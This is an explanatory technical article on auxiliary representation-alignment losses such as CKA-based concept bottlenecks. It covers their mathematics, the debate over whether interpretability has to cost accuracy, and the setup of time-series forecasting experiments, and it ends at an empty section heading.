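# Training neural networks towards human-readable concepts: what an auxiliary representation-alignment loss costs in accuracy

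## What an alignment loss is and what it is meant to buy

A neural network turns an input into an answer through layers of intermediate numbers, which rarely correspond to anything a person would recognise. An alignment loss is an extra term in the training objective that pulls some of these numbers towards a quantity people understand, so that a user can later read, check or change that quantity inside the network. The extra term affects the same parameters the network uses for its main task, so it can make the network worse at that task. How much worse depends on the task, the quantity and the weight given to the extra term.

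In the best-documented case, van Sprang, Acar and Zuidema (2026), in *Enforcing Interpretability using Concept Bottleneck Transformer Layers for Time Series*, trained a network to forecast the hourly electricity consumption of 321 customers, and at the same time trained one part of one layer to resemble the hour of day. The forecast error, here the mean squared gap between predicted and actual consumption, is the *task loss*. The numbers that a layer, or part of a layer, produces for an input are its *representation* of that input. The hour of day is the *concept*, a quantity that people understand and can compute or label for every input. The *alignment loss* is a penalty that grows as the chosen representation becomes less similar to the concept. (Alignment in this sense is a relation between two sets of numbers. It has nothing to do with whether an AI system pursues the goals its makers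 intended.)

This layer, called the *bottleneck layer*, has three parts. One is assigned to the hour of day, and another to the output of a simple linear forecaster, which predicts the next value as a weighted sum of past values. The third, the *free component*, has no assigned concept or alignment loss, so it can carry any information that helps the forecast.

### The objective in two notations

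Training minimises a weighted average of the two losses:

$$\text{total loss} = (1-\alpha)\times\text{task loss} + \alpha\times\text{alignment loss}$$

The *alignment weight* α ranges from 0 to 1, where 0 is ordinary training. Van Sprang and colleagues used α = 0.3 for their benchmark runs.

Other papers leave the task loss alone and put a multiplier on the second term:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{task loss} + \lambda\times\text{alignment loss}$$

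Dividing the first formula by (1−α) gives the second, with λ = α/(1−α), or equivalently α = λ/(1+λ). Dividing by a positive constant does not move the minimum, so the two formulas describe the same trade-off. An α of 0.3 corresponds to λ ≈ 0.43, 0.5 to λ = 1, and 0.7 to λ ≈ 2.33, while an α of 1 has no finite λ.

For any α below 1, the layers after the bottleneck learn from the task loss alone, because the alignment loss does not reach them. At exactly α = 1 the task loss drops out, and those layers get no training signal at all. A network at α = 1 has therefore not been trained to forecast, so its results don't show how much accuracy is lost under a very heavy alignment weight.

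The two notations give exactly the same minimum but only approximately the same training run. At α = 0.7 the gradient is 0.3 times as long as in the λ version, so plain gradient descent would take shorter steps. Adam, the optimiser in the electricity experiments, cancels most of this difference by dividing each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size.

Weights are also hard to compare between papers. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, add up the losses of all their concepts, while van Sprang and colleagues average them. With 112 bird attributes, the λ of 0.01 that Koh's team chose multiplies the average attribute loss by 1.12, which is equivalent to a substantial α of about 0.53. The range of each loss matters too. Squared error has no upper limit, while the alignment loss in the electricity case never exceeds 1, so α = 0.3 does not mean that the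 concept has 30% of the influence.

### Linear CKA

An alignment loss needs a way to score similarity. The hour of day is one number per time step and the representation is many, so one cannot simply be subtracted from the other. The electricity network uses *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* to compare networks. CKA compares relations between examples instead of individual neurons. For each representation, it takes the dot product between every pair of examples, which gives a square table of how alike the examples are. It then measures how well the two tables agree. The tables are the same size even when the representations have different widths.

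For plain dot products the calculation reduces to a short formula, linear CKA:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^{2}}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

X and Y have one row per example and one column per number, and are centred so that each column has a mean of zero. The Frobenius norm, marked F, is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and the alignment loss is 1 minus the average score over the concepts. Statisticians have called the same quantity the RV coefficient since 1976.

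When both representations consist of a single number, X and Y are columns x and y, every matrix product collapses to a sum, and the formula becomes

$$\mathrm{CKA}(x,y)=\frac{\left(\sum_i x_i y_i\right)^2}{\sum_i x_i^2\,\sum_i y_i^2}$$

This is the squared correlation between x and y.

Suppose four examples are at hours 0, 6, 12 and 18, and one neuron's activations on them are 1, 2, 4 and 5. The mean hour is 9, so the centred hours are −9, −3, 3 and 9, and their squares add up to 180. The mean activation is 3, so the centred activations are −2, −1, 1 and 2, and their squares add up to 10. Multiplying the centred values in pairs gives 18, 3, 3 and 18, which add up to 42. The score is 42² / (180 × 10) = 1764/1800 = 0.98. Doubling every activation or flipping every activation's sign leaves the score at 0.98.

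If the activations are instead 2, 4, 4 and 2, the centred values are −1, 1, 1 and −1, the products are 9, −3, 3 and −9, and the score is 0. The neuron's activation varies with the hour, but linear CKA measures only straight-line relations. If the hour is encoded as a number from 0 to 23, the penalty pulls the representation towards a value that rises steadily all day and drops at midnight. Electricity demand does not follow that pattern, so later layers have to construct the daily demand curve from it.

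Now suppose the representation has two numbers. The first is a perfect copy of the hour on a smaller scale: −3, −1, 1, 3. The second is 1, −1, −1, 1, which is uncorrelated with the hour and tracks something else, perhaps the temperature on those days. The numerator of the formula is 60² = 3600. The matrix XᵀX has 20 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is √416, about 20.4. The score is 3600 / (20.4 × 180), which is again 0.98. The same score can therefore come from a slightly inaccurate copy of the hour with nothing else in the representation, or from an exact copy alongside unrelated information that can also be read perfectly.

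Kornblith and colleagues wanted a score that stays the same under rotation (mixing the numbers in a way that preserves distances between examples) and overall rescaling, but not under every invertible linear map. They proved that a score invariant to all such maps gives the same value for any two full-rank representations at least as wide as the number of examples, so it is useless for comparing them. In an alignment loss, invariance to rotation means the component can represent the hour across all its neurons, and no single neuron has to represent it alone.

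### Where the idea came from

*CHOQOLATE* (2026), a paper on concept models for images, traces the idea of predicting human-readable attributes before predicting the answer to attribute-based methods from 2009. Those methods needed a person to label the attributes of every training example. End-to-end networks soon beat them on accuracy, and Koh and colleagues attribute to this the general impression that working through concepts reduces accuracy.

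Their 2020 paper revived the plan under the name *concept bottleneck model*. To turn almost any network into one, they resize a layer so that it has one neuron per concept, add a loss that trains each neuron to match its concept, and let the rest of the network use only that layer's output. Their example is a radiologist who grades arthritis from a knee X-ray. An ordinary network gives her only a grade, but a concept bottleneck model also shows her that it has found a bone spur. If she decides that the spur is an artefact of the image, she can correct that one value and get a new grade. She can also check what the grade would have been without the spur.

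An alignment loss is mainly meant to let people read the concepts in a network accurately and change them. Koh and colleagues recovered concepts less accurately when they trained an ordinary network and looked for the concepts afterwards, and finding a concept in a network isn't enough to know how to change it there. The concept labels are the main expense, and newer image models avoid much of it by taking their concepts from networks trained on captioned pictures.

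A separate line of work turned similarity scores into training losses. CKA was first used to measure similarity, but it is differentiable, so a network can train on it directly. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) lists a 2022 conference paper by Saha, Bialkowski and Khalifa that used CKA for distillation, the transfer of knowledge from one network to another. *Continuous transfer of neural network representational similarity for incremental learning* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2023) used a CKA-based loss to transfer representations layer by layer from a pre-trained network to one that learns new classes in stages. The target in this work is another network's activity, which may be as hard to interpret as the network trained to match it.

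Van Sprang, Acar and Zuidema (2024), in *Enforcing Interpretability in Time Series Transformers*, combined the two lines of work by keeping the CKA loss and replacing the teacher network with concepts. They knew of no earlier concept bottleneck built from CKA. The concepts they chose also avoid the labelling problem, because every time series comes with timestamps and anyone can fit a linear forecaster to it. The linear forecaster is in effect still a teacher, but it is simple enough for people to read.

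### Hard and soft bottlenecks

These designs differ in how much the later layers can use besides the concepts. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) describes a design at the strict end, the *hard* concept bottleneck of Havasi and colleagues, which passes only yes-or-no concept predictions to the later layers. With 112 attributes, at most 112 bits about each photograph can reach the final answer. If the attributes leave out something that separates two species, the later layers cannot recover it.

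The ordinary concept bottleneck of Koh and colleagues is looser. Everything still passes through one number per concept, but in the bird task that number is a real-valued score, which can carry more information than a yes or no. When the two losses train the network jointly, the network can also adjust its version of a concept to suit the task.

The similarity penalty in the electricity network is even softer. Each concept has a whole block of numbers, which van Sprang and colleagues want to be "similar, but not identical" to the concept. They removed the residual connection, the shortcut that normally carries information around a layer, so all information has to go through the bottleneck layer, but it can still go through the free component.

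The route matters because it determines how editing a predicted concept affects the answer. Koh's paper warns that the edit changes nothing if the network predicts concepts on a side branch, as many networks with auxiliary losses do, because the answer doesn't depend on that branch. If the answer depends on both the concepts and a side channel from the input, the edit has an effect, but it may not reflect the concept's full influence, since the side channel may carry the same concept. The free component is a side channel of this sort, but researchers can inspect its contents.

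A soft penalty should therefore reduce accuracy less than a hard bottleneck, almost by construction, because it restricts the network less. For the same reason, a small drop in accuracy under a soft penalty is weaker evidence that networks can be made readable without losing much accuracy.

### Three things that "interpretable" can mean

In a paper, "interpretable" can mean that a network's representation scores high on similarity to a concept, that the representation holds the concept and nothing else, or that the output responds correctly when someone edits the concept. A network can have one of these properties without the others, so any claim about the accuracy lost to interpretability has to be considered against all three.

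A high similarity score is the easiest result to obtain, since training optimises it directly. In the 2026 electricity experiments, the hour-of-day component reached a CKA of 0.99. If a concept is a single number, a linear readout from the component is guaranteed to explain a share of the concept's variance at least as large as the CKA score, on the same examples. This guarantee does not extend to concepts made of many numbers. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) started from random noise and adjusted it by gradient steps until its CKA with recordings from monkey brains came close to 1. On one of their five datasets, a decoder still could not recover the animal's task from the optimised data as well as from the recordings. CKA depends mostly on the directions in which the data vary most, and the information about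 the task lay partly in directions with less variation.

A representation can score high on alignment and still hold more than the concept. In the four-hour example, the score was 0.98 even though the representation also held a second quantity. Almudévar and colleagues point out that the usual concept loss in concept bottleneck models requires a component to be enough to predict its concept but doesn't limit what else it encodes. In the worst case, the component could encode the entire input and still satisfy the loss. CKA is somewhat stricter because unrelated variation lowers the score, but small variation lowers it very little. The literature calls this extra information leakage. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) raised a related doubt when its tests found that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input images.

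Editing is the most practical test, and its results do not simply follow the similarity score. In the 2024 experiments, van Sprang and colleagues gave the electricity network a clock that ran up to 23 hours late, then replaced the hour-of-day component's activations with those from a run with the right clock. The edit made forecasts worse for small delays when the component was an attention head, which mixes information across time steps, even though its CKA with the hour was 0.99. The edit improved forecasts at every delay when the component was a slice of the feed-forward block, which processes each time step separately and had a CKA of only 0.77. In the 2026 version, the feed-forward component scored 0.99 and the edit worked there too. Koh and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion on X-rays, where networks with similar task and concept accuracy responded differently to corrected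 concepts.

A successful edit also does not show what else a component contains, so a component with a lot of leakage could still pass this test. In the clock experiment, the replacement activations came from the same consumption data, so the edit preserved anything the component encoded about that data besides the hour.

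## What the mathematics of a weighted sum predicts

Before any training, the form of the weighted sum determines the direction in which the two losses can move on the training data as α grows. It also explains why the same α can be harmless in one network and severely damaging in another.

### Training error cannot fall as the weight grows

Take two alignment weights, α and a larger one, β, and suppose that training finds the exact minimum of the total loss at each. Let T be the task loss and A the alignment loss on the training data, with a subscript for the weight that produced the network. Each network is the best one for its own weight, so neither total can improve if the two networks swap places:

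$$(1-\alpha)T_\alpha+\alpha A_\alpha\le(1-\alpha)T_\beta+\alpha A_\beta$$

$$(1-\beta)T_\beta+\beta A_\beta\le(1-\beta)T_\alpha+\beta A_\alpha$$

Adding the inequalities, collecting terms and dividing by β − α gives

$$A_\beta-A_\alpha\le T_\beta-T_\alpha$$

If the task loss were lower at β, the alignment loss would have to be lower there too. The β network would then do better than the α network on both losses, so the α network could not be the best one for α. If the alignment loss were higher at β, the task loss would have to be higher there too. The α network would then do better on both losses, so the β network could not be the best one for β. Therefore, as α grows, the training task loss never falls and the alignment loss never rises.

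The proof holds for losses of any shape and any network design, provided both stay the same at the two weights. Van Sprang and colleagues removed the residual connection around their bottleneck and accepted that this alone might reduce accuracy. To isolate the effect of the alignment loss, their network must therefore be compared with the same bottleneck network trained at α = 0, because a standard transformer differs from it in both architecture and training loss.

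Training does not find the exact minimum of a neural network's loss, but the proof still holds if each network has a lower total loss than the other at the α it was trained with. If the training task loss is 0.20 at α = 0 and 0.18 at α = 0.3, the run at α = 0 must have stopped short of its minimum, because the second network forecasts the training data better even though the first was trained only to forecast. That can easily happen in the electricity experiments, where van Sprang's team stopped training early, within 25 passes through the data.

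The same two inequalities also limit how much task loss is added per unit of alignment loss removed. When the weight rises from α to β, this ratio lies between α/(1−α) and β/(1−β), which are the same two weights in the λ notation. Raising the weight from 0.3 to 0.5 therefore adds between 0.43 and 1 unit of training task loss for each unit of alignment loss removed. Raising it from 0 to 0.3 adds at most 0.43 per unit, and since 1 − CKA is never greater than 1, the training task loss cannot rise by more than 0.43 in total. This limit is loose, because if the consumption series have a variance of 1, always predicting the mean gives an error of only about 1.

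The error on new data can fall as α grows. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, split a trained model's error into the lowest training error it could have reached, the amount by which training missed that minimum, and the gap between training data and new data. For a weighted sum, the best reachable training task loss cannot fall as α grows, so if the error on held-out data falls, either training came closer to its minimum, the network generalised better, or the difference is noise from the random starting point or a small test set.

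If adding an alignment loss lowers the held-out error, the training task loss helps explain why. If the training task loss also falls, the alignment loss probably made the network easier to train, for instance by giving a middle layer a direct signal. If the training task loss rises, the alignment loss probably kept the network from fitting chance patterns in the training data. Either conclusion requires a difference larger than the spread between repeated runs.

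### Two losses in conflict

The smallest example of a conflict has one adjustable number, w. The task loss (w−a)² is lowest at w = a, the alignment loss (w−b)² is lowest at w = b, and a − b = 1. The total is

$$(1-\alpha)(w-a)^2+\alpha(w-b)^2$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives w = (1−α)a + αb, so w moves from a to b in proportion to α. The task loss is then α² and the alignment loss is (1−α)². With a = 3 and b = 2:

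| α | w | Task loss | Alignment loss | Task loss added per further unit of alignment loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 2.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 2.33 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 9.00 |

At α = 0.1, the alignment loss has dropped by 19%, and the task loss is 1% of what it would be at w = b. Going from 0.9 to 1 removes the last 0.01 of alignment loss and adds 0.19 to the task loss. Equal steps in α therefore have very unequal effects on accuracy. Each step of 0.2 in the table adds more task loss than the last (0.08, 0.16, 0.24, 0.32). These numbers hold only if the two losses are equally steep, which real losses rarely are.

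When the losses are smooth, a small weight on the alignment loss generally lowers that loss by much more than it raises the task loss. The slope of the task loss is zero at its minimum, so a small step of size ε raises it only in proportion to ε². The alignment loss usually has a nonzero slope there, so the same step lowers it in proportion to ε. If the task loss curves upwards in every direction, the task loss added at a small weight λ is about λ/2 times the alignment loss removed. In the table, α = 0.1 corresponds to λ = 0.11 and adds 0.01 to the task loss while removing 0.19 from the alignment loss. That ratio is 0.053, close to the predicted 0.056.

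There are exceptions. A task loss with a sharp corner at its minimum, such as |w−3|, holds w at exactly 3 until α reaches 1/3, so a smaller weight changes neither the task loss nor the alignment. Linear CKA can have a similar effect. For single numbers it is a squared correlation, which has zero slope where the correlation is zero, so if the ordinary network's component happens to be completely uncorrelated with the concept, a very small α may leave it that way. And a network that stopped training early isn't at a minimum, so a small change caused by the alignment loss can raise or lower its task loss in proportion to the size of the change.

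### Two losses that agree

Sometimes one setting of the network's parameters minimises both the task loss and the alignment loss. For any α strictly between 0 and 1, that setting also minimises their weighted sum, and any setting that does worse on either loss has a higher sum. Adding the alignment loss therefore does not raise the task loss on the training data at the exact minimum.

Suppose a model has two adjustable numbers, u and v, with task loss (u−3)² and alignment loss (v−2)². The weighted total is lowest at u = 3 and v = 2 for every α strictly between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the total no longer depends on u, so training leaves u unchanged, as it does the layers after the bottleneck in the electricity network. If u started at 0, it stays there, and the task loss is 9 instead of 0.

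In practice the jump can look like a steep slope just below 1. At α = 0.99 the task gradient is only a hundredth of its usual size. After 100 steps of plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.1, u would still be far from 3 and the task loss would be about 6. At α = 0.3 the same 100 steps would bring the task loss practically to zero. Adam removes much of this slowdown for parameters that only the task loss trains, but not for parameters that both losses share. Poor accuracy at a very high α can therefore come from slow training, even when the same parameters minimize both losses.

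Whether the two objectives agree depends largely on how much room the bottleneck layer has. The electricity network can compute both concepts, the hour and the linear forecast, from the timestamps and past values in its input, although the linear forecast may be hard to reproduce in full at the bottleneck because the encoder subtracts a moving average after every block. Suppose the best forecast needs four independent numbers from the bottleneck layer, which has room for exactly four. Reserving one place for the hour then displaces a needed number unless the hour is already one of the four. A fifth place would remove the conflict, and the free component provides such places. Van Sprang and colleagues describe it as partly restoring what they lost by removing the residual connection.

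Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, proved a related result for networks that learn several tasks through a shared hidden layer. If the network is linear and its hidden layer is at least as wide as the number of tasks, every task reaches its own optimum simultaneously. The *Pareto front*, the set of models that cannot improve on one loss without getting worse on another, then shrinks to one point, and any choice of loss weights leads there. They also showed that a nonlinear network with one hidden unit per training example per task can fit every label of every task exactly. For 10,000 examples and two tasks, that means 20,000 hidden units.

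These theorems support the intuition about spare capacity but don't transfer directly to an alignment loss. In the theorems, each task has its own output weights, so the hidden layer can encode what a task needs in any form. An alignment loss requires a particular form in a particular place. Fitting every training label exactly also means fitting the noise in the labels, so agreement between the losses on the training data does not guarantee good forecasts.

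### When the weight works like a switch

In the conflict example, every compromise between task and alignment is the best choice for some α. This is because the Pareto front, plotted with the task loss on one axis and the alignment loss on the other, curves towards the corner where both losses are zero.

Suppose instead that the Pareto front bulges outwards, as a quarter circle from (0, 1) to (1, 0), where the first number is the task loss. The best balanced network has both losses at 0.71, so its total is 0.71 at every α. At least one of the networks at the ends always has a total of 0.5 or less. Below α = 0.5 the minimum is the network with perfect accuracy and no alignment, above 0.5 it is the network with perfect alignment and a task loss of 1, and at 0.5 the two tie. The networks in between are all on the Pareto front, but no value of α selects any of them.

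When the front bulges outwards, a sweep over α would show a flat task loss and then a jump, much as when the two losses agree. But the alignment loss would stay high until the jump, whereas it is already low along the flat stretch when the losses agree.

This can't happen with convex losses, but the losses of neural networks aren't convex. Hu and colleagues showed how it arises in a two-layer linear network with fewer hidden units than tasks, so that the tasks have to share units. With one hidden unit, the achievable combinations of losses form several curved surfaces, and a balanced solution can lie in the valley where two of them meet. A weighted sum can reach a point on a surface only if the task weights are proportional to the surface's slope at that point. Where two surfaces with different slopes meet, no set of weights can match both slopes, so a weighted sum can't reach a solution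 there.

For one hidden unit, the paper gives an exact condition for a weighted sum to reach the whole front. It must be possible to flip the signs of some of the tasks' best predictions so that no two tasks have negatively correlated predictions. The proof that this condition is necessary makes technical assumptions about the front, which the paper removes for three tasks. Two tasks always meet the condition, since flipping one sign turns a negative correlation positive. Three tasks fail it if their best predictions are all negatively correlated with each other, because flipping one makes it positively correlated with the other two but leaves those two negatively correlated. If the predictions are random draws from a symmetric distribution, the chance of meeting the condition shrinks very fast as the number of tasks grows.

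Hu's team then trained a network with one hidden unit to predict three of the torques in robot-arm data, using 100,000 random weightings of the three losses. The solutions clustered near the corners of the front and partly along its edges, where the network predicts one or two of the torques well at the expense of the rest. Two optimisers designed for multiple tasks found balanced solutions that none of the weightings had reached.

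For a single neuron and a single-number concept, an alignment loss fits this theory exactly. In this case, 1 − CKA is the share of the concept's variance that the best straight-line prediction from the neuron misses, so the alignment loss is an ordinary regression task. One forecast and one concept make two tasks, so in a linear network a weighted sum can reach the whole front. If the best forecast is uncorrelated with the concept, and the task loss is also a share of variance, the front is a straight line. The neuron then encodes only the forecast when α is below 0.5 and only the concept when α is above it, and at exactly 0.5 every point on the front has the same weighted loss. If their correlation is 0.5, the neuron changes smoothly with α, and at α = 0.5 it misses a quarter of the variance of each.

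The electricity network has three objectives, the forecast and two concepts, which is enough that a weighted sum can miss balanced solutions. But this network gives each concept its own block of neurons. It is also nonlinear, and Hu's team did not know whether their results extend to nonlinear networks. Among networks too narrow for all the tasks, their proofs cover only those with a single hidden unit or with one unit fewer than the number of tasks.

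Weighted sums work better in practice than this theory would suggest. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) reports that networks trained on a plain sum of the task losses, with standard regularisation, matched or beat specialised multi-task optimisers on popular benchmarks. Hu and colleagues accept results of this kind and think a new theory is needed to explain them. One plausible explanation is that large networks have enough capacity for the Pareto front to be close to a single point, in which case missing its middle would hardly matter. Comparing final scores also doesn't test whether a method can reach every trade-off between the tasks.

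Hu's paper proposes randomisation as a remedy. If a system uses one network for a random half of its inputs and another for the rest, its expected losses are the average of the two networks' losses. On the quarter circle, mixing the two ends gives 0.5 for each loss, which is lower than the balanced network's 0.71. This does not suit interpretability well, because half of the answers would come from a network with no alignment to the concept. On such a front, it is more useful to minimise the task loss subject to a fixed limit on the alignment loss.

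### Does interpretability have to cost accuracy?

Researchers have long disagreed about whether readable models must be less accurate. A chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, shows performance falling as explainability rises. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objected that the chart's axes have no units and that it is not based on data. She called the idea that this trade-off is necessary a "myth".

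Dziugaite and colleagues left interpretability undefined. They assumed only that someone can judge each model in a large class as interpretable or not, and that training picks the interpretable model with the fewest errors on the training data. The best model in a subset cannot beat the best model in the whole class, so restricting the choice to interpretable models makes both the lowest achievable error and the lowest training error stay the same or rise. The chosen model's error on new data can rise or fall, because a smaller class also gives training fewer opportunities to overfit.

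The effect of the restriction on accuracy depends heavily on the amount of data. Standard bounds on the gap between training error and true error shrink like √(C/m), where C measures the flexibility of the class and m is the number of examples. Suppose C is 100 for the whole class and 25 for the interpretable subset, and the subset's best model is 2 percentage points worse. Ignoring constant factors, 10,000 examples give gaps of 10 points for the whole class and 5 for the subset, so the restriction could improve accuracy overall. With a million examples, the gaps are 1 point and 0.5, and the restriction probably lowers accuracy. These gaps are upper bounds, so they show what can happen but don't predict any particular result.

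The smaller class can also lose its advantage when the best model in a class makes almost no errors, because the gap can then shrink like C/m instead. If the whole class contains a near-perfect model and the subset doesn't, then with 10,000 examples the whole class has a gap of about 1 point against the subset's 5, so the larger class has both the more accurate best model and the smaller gap.

A restriction can also make training harder. Dziugaite's team give the example of rules that join three conditions with "or", where each condition is a list of facts joined with "and". People can read such a rule, but under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can reliably find one that fits the data. An efficient algorithm can learn the rule if it is rewritten as a long list of conditions joined with "and", each made from three facts joined with "or". With 10 yes-or-no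 inputs there are 8,000 possible conditions, so the result may be unreadable. The two versions make the same predictions, so the accuracy lost by requiring the readable one comes entirely from the difficulty of finding it.

*Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) treats interpretability as a restriction and locates its trade-off with accuracy in cases where no accurate model is interpretable. Whether a trade-off exists therefore depends a lot on how many accurate models there are.

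Rudin argues that there are usually many models with about the same accuracy. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the *Rashomon effect*, after Kurosawa's film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Her 2018 paper makes the claim mainly for structured data with meaningful features, such as a person's age or criminal record. A model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary system used in US courts that takes more than 130 inputs. In a project on failures in New York's power grid, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Readable models helped her team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved accuracy more than changing the algorithm did.

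*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) states the idea as theorems. Its *Rashomon set* contains every model whose training loss is within a chosen tolerance of the best. To see why the set's size matters, suppose that 1% of 100,000 models are nearly as good as the best. If 526 of the models are picked at random, there is at least a 99% chance that their lowest training loss is guaranteed to be close to the lowest true loss among all 100,000. If only 0.1% are that good, 5,156 models must be picked.

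Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that nobody picks interpretable models at random, so their more realistic theorem replaces random selection with two conditions. Small changes in a model's predictions must change the loss only slightly, and every good complex model must have a simple model close to it. If the set of good models, called the Rashomon set, is also large enough to hold several well-separated clusters, each cluster contains a simple model that is also accurate. They admit that most of these conditions are hard to verify, and suggest checking whether very different algorithms perform about equally well on the same data, as a practical sign of a large Rashomon set.

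The later work traces large Rashomon sets to noise, meaning outcomes that the inputs don't fully determine. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) argues that noise makes flexible models generalise badly, so analysts choose simpler model classes, in which a larger fraction of models is close to the best. The paper proves that adding noise to the inputs increases this fraction for ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) mentions the contrasting case of a complicated function that determines every label without noise.

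Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that a large Rashomon effect and a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity do not occur together if there is enough noise and simple models can approximate complex ones well. She treats images and language as exceptions, because an image of a chair always contains a chair, and accepts that very complex networks dominate there. Forecasting household electricity demand is clearly a noisy problem.

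The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Dziugaite and colleagues treat the Rashomon results as the case where the best interpretable model is nearly as good as the best model overall, and the reduction in overfitting more than makes up for the difference. They prove that restricting the set of models can't improve the best fit to the training data, and Rudin doesn't claim that it can. The two sides still disagree about how often the loss is large, which proofs can't settle for real data.

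Neither argument applies directly to a soft alignment loss, which penalises poorly aligned networks without forbidding them. Yet for any α below 1, the network that minimises the weighted sum also has the lowest task loss among all networks that are at least as well aligned, because any such network with a lower task loss would also have a lower weighted sum. Each α therefore corresponds to a limit on the alignment loss. That limit depends on the training data, however, while Dziugaite's team require the interpretable subset to be independent of the data and list the dependent case as an open problem. They also assume yes-or-no classification with independent examples, and hourly forecasting meets neither condition. The claim about training error still holds, because comparing the two networks proves it directly, but the claims about overfitting don't necessarily apply.

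Semenova's theorems are about simple functions from inputs to outputs, whereas an alignment loss acts on a network's internal representations. Two networks can give identical forecasts while only one has a component that resembles the hour of day. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) similarly observes that many large networks perform equally well with different internal mechanisms, and it uses a fixed library of concepts to narrow the choice during training. If the free component is wide enough, aligned networks can compute everything ordinary ones can, so every good model has an aligned counterpart whether or not the data are noisy. Without a free component, later layers have to work from the blocks trained to resemble the hour and the linear forecast. The noise in the outcomes then matters, and so does how close such networks can come to the best ones.

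For questions of accuracy, the tolerance that defines the Rashomon set has to apply to the task loss alone. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) applies it to the loss plus a weighted penalty. That definition seems to suit a soft alignment loss better, but the set can then include models whose good alignment makes up for poor forecasts.

With that definition, a single network with low task and alignment losses limits how much task loss the weighted sum can add. Suppose some network has a training task loss within 0.01 of the lowest possible and an alignment loss of 0.05. At α = 0.3, where λ is about 0.43, its total in the λ notation is at most 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.05, or about 0.031, above the lowest possible task loss. The network that minimises the weighted sum has a total no higher than that, so its task loss is at most 0.031 above the lowest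 possible and its alignment loss is at most 0.031/0.43, or about 0.07. This holds even if the front bulges outwards. The theorems on Rashomon sets do not establish that a network with two such low losses exists for a given concept and layer, so experiments are needed to find out.

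## Forecasting benchmarks with and without the alignment loss

Van Sprang and colleagues tested their bottleneck on six public forecasting datasets. Without a free component, the network with a feed-forward bottleneck had 1% to 5.5% more test error than an ordinary network of the same size. These increases are too small to distinguish from random variation on any single dataset, but the error rose on all six. A bottleneck in the attention block raised the error by 3% to 37%. Some entries in the published tables look wrong, and two of them make the bottleneck look better than it probably is.

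### Building and training the network

The starting point is the Autoformer, a transformer that Wu and colleagues designed in 2021 for forecasting many steps ahead. Its encoder reads a window of past values, and its decoder produces the forecast. The network also receives four time features for every time step, including those it has to forecast: hour of day, day of week, day of month and day of year.

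Van Sprang and colleagues turn this into a bottleneck network as follows:

1. They fit a linear autoregressive (AR) model to the training data. This is the linear forecaster that serves as a concept, with one weight for every past step in the input window.
2. They build an Autoformer with three encoder layers and one decoder layer, and make the second encoder layer the bottleneck. They chose the encoder because it concentrates on seasonal patterns.
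3. Inside that layer they pick either the attention block or the feed-forward block. An attention block already consists of separate heads, so the heads become the components. A feed-forward block has a single output, which they cut into slices.
4. They remove the residual connection around the chosen block.
5. They assign one component to the AR model and another to the hour of day. In some runs they add a free component.
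6. They train the whole network with α = 0.3, using batches of 32 and a learning rate of 0.0001.

Step 4 is a small change in the formula. If S is the input to the feed-forward block, an ordinary encoder layer outputs

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathrm{FF}(S)+S)$$

where FF is the feed-forward block and LayerNorm rescales the result. The bottleneck layer outputs LayerNorm(FF(S)) instead. In the ordinary layer, the block only has to compute a correction to S. In the bottleneck layer, anything in S that later layers need has to survive the block itself.

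The team trained every network five times from different random seeds. Each run took about 30 minutes on one consumer graphics card. The datasets differ a lot in how far ahead the forecasts reach:

| Dataset | What it records | Steps forecast | Time covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Hourly consumption of 321 customers | 96 | 4 days |
| Traffic | Hourly road occupancy on San Francisco Bay Area freeways | 96 | 4 days |
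| Weather | 21 measurements, every 10 minutes | 96 | 16 hours |
| Illness | Weekly share of US patients with flu-like illness | 24 | 24 weeks |
| Exchange rate | Daily rates of eight countries | 96 | 96 days |
| ETT | Load and oil temperature of electricity transformers, every 15 minutes | 96 | 24 hours |

These are the shortest horizons in Wu's original benchmark, so the results don't show whether the bottleneck does more harm in longer forecasts.

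Hour of day is an odd concept for two of the datasets, daily exchange rates and weekly illness figures, because their timestamps normally all have the same hour. Centring then turns the concept into a column of zeros, and the CKA formula becomes zero divided by zero. Software often avoids this by adding a tiny constant to the denominator, which would fix the score at 0 and leave the component nothing to learn from the concept. The experiments may have used a different time feature for these datasets, since the paper's introduction describes the concept more loosely as "time information (e.g. hour-of-day)". If they did use the hour, only the AR model worked as a concept there, and the component meant for the hour was effectively unconstrained by the alignment loss.

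### Errors against a network of the same size

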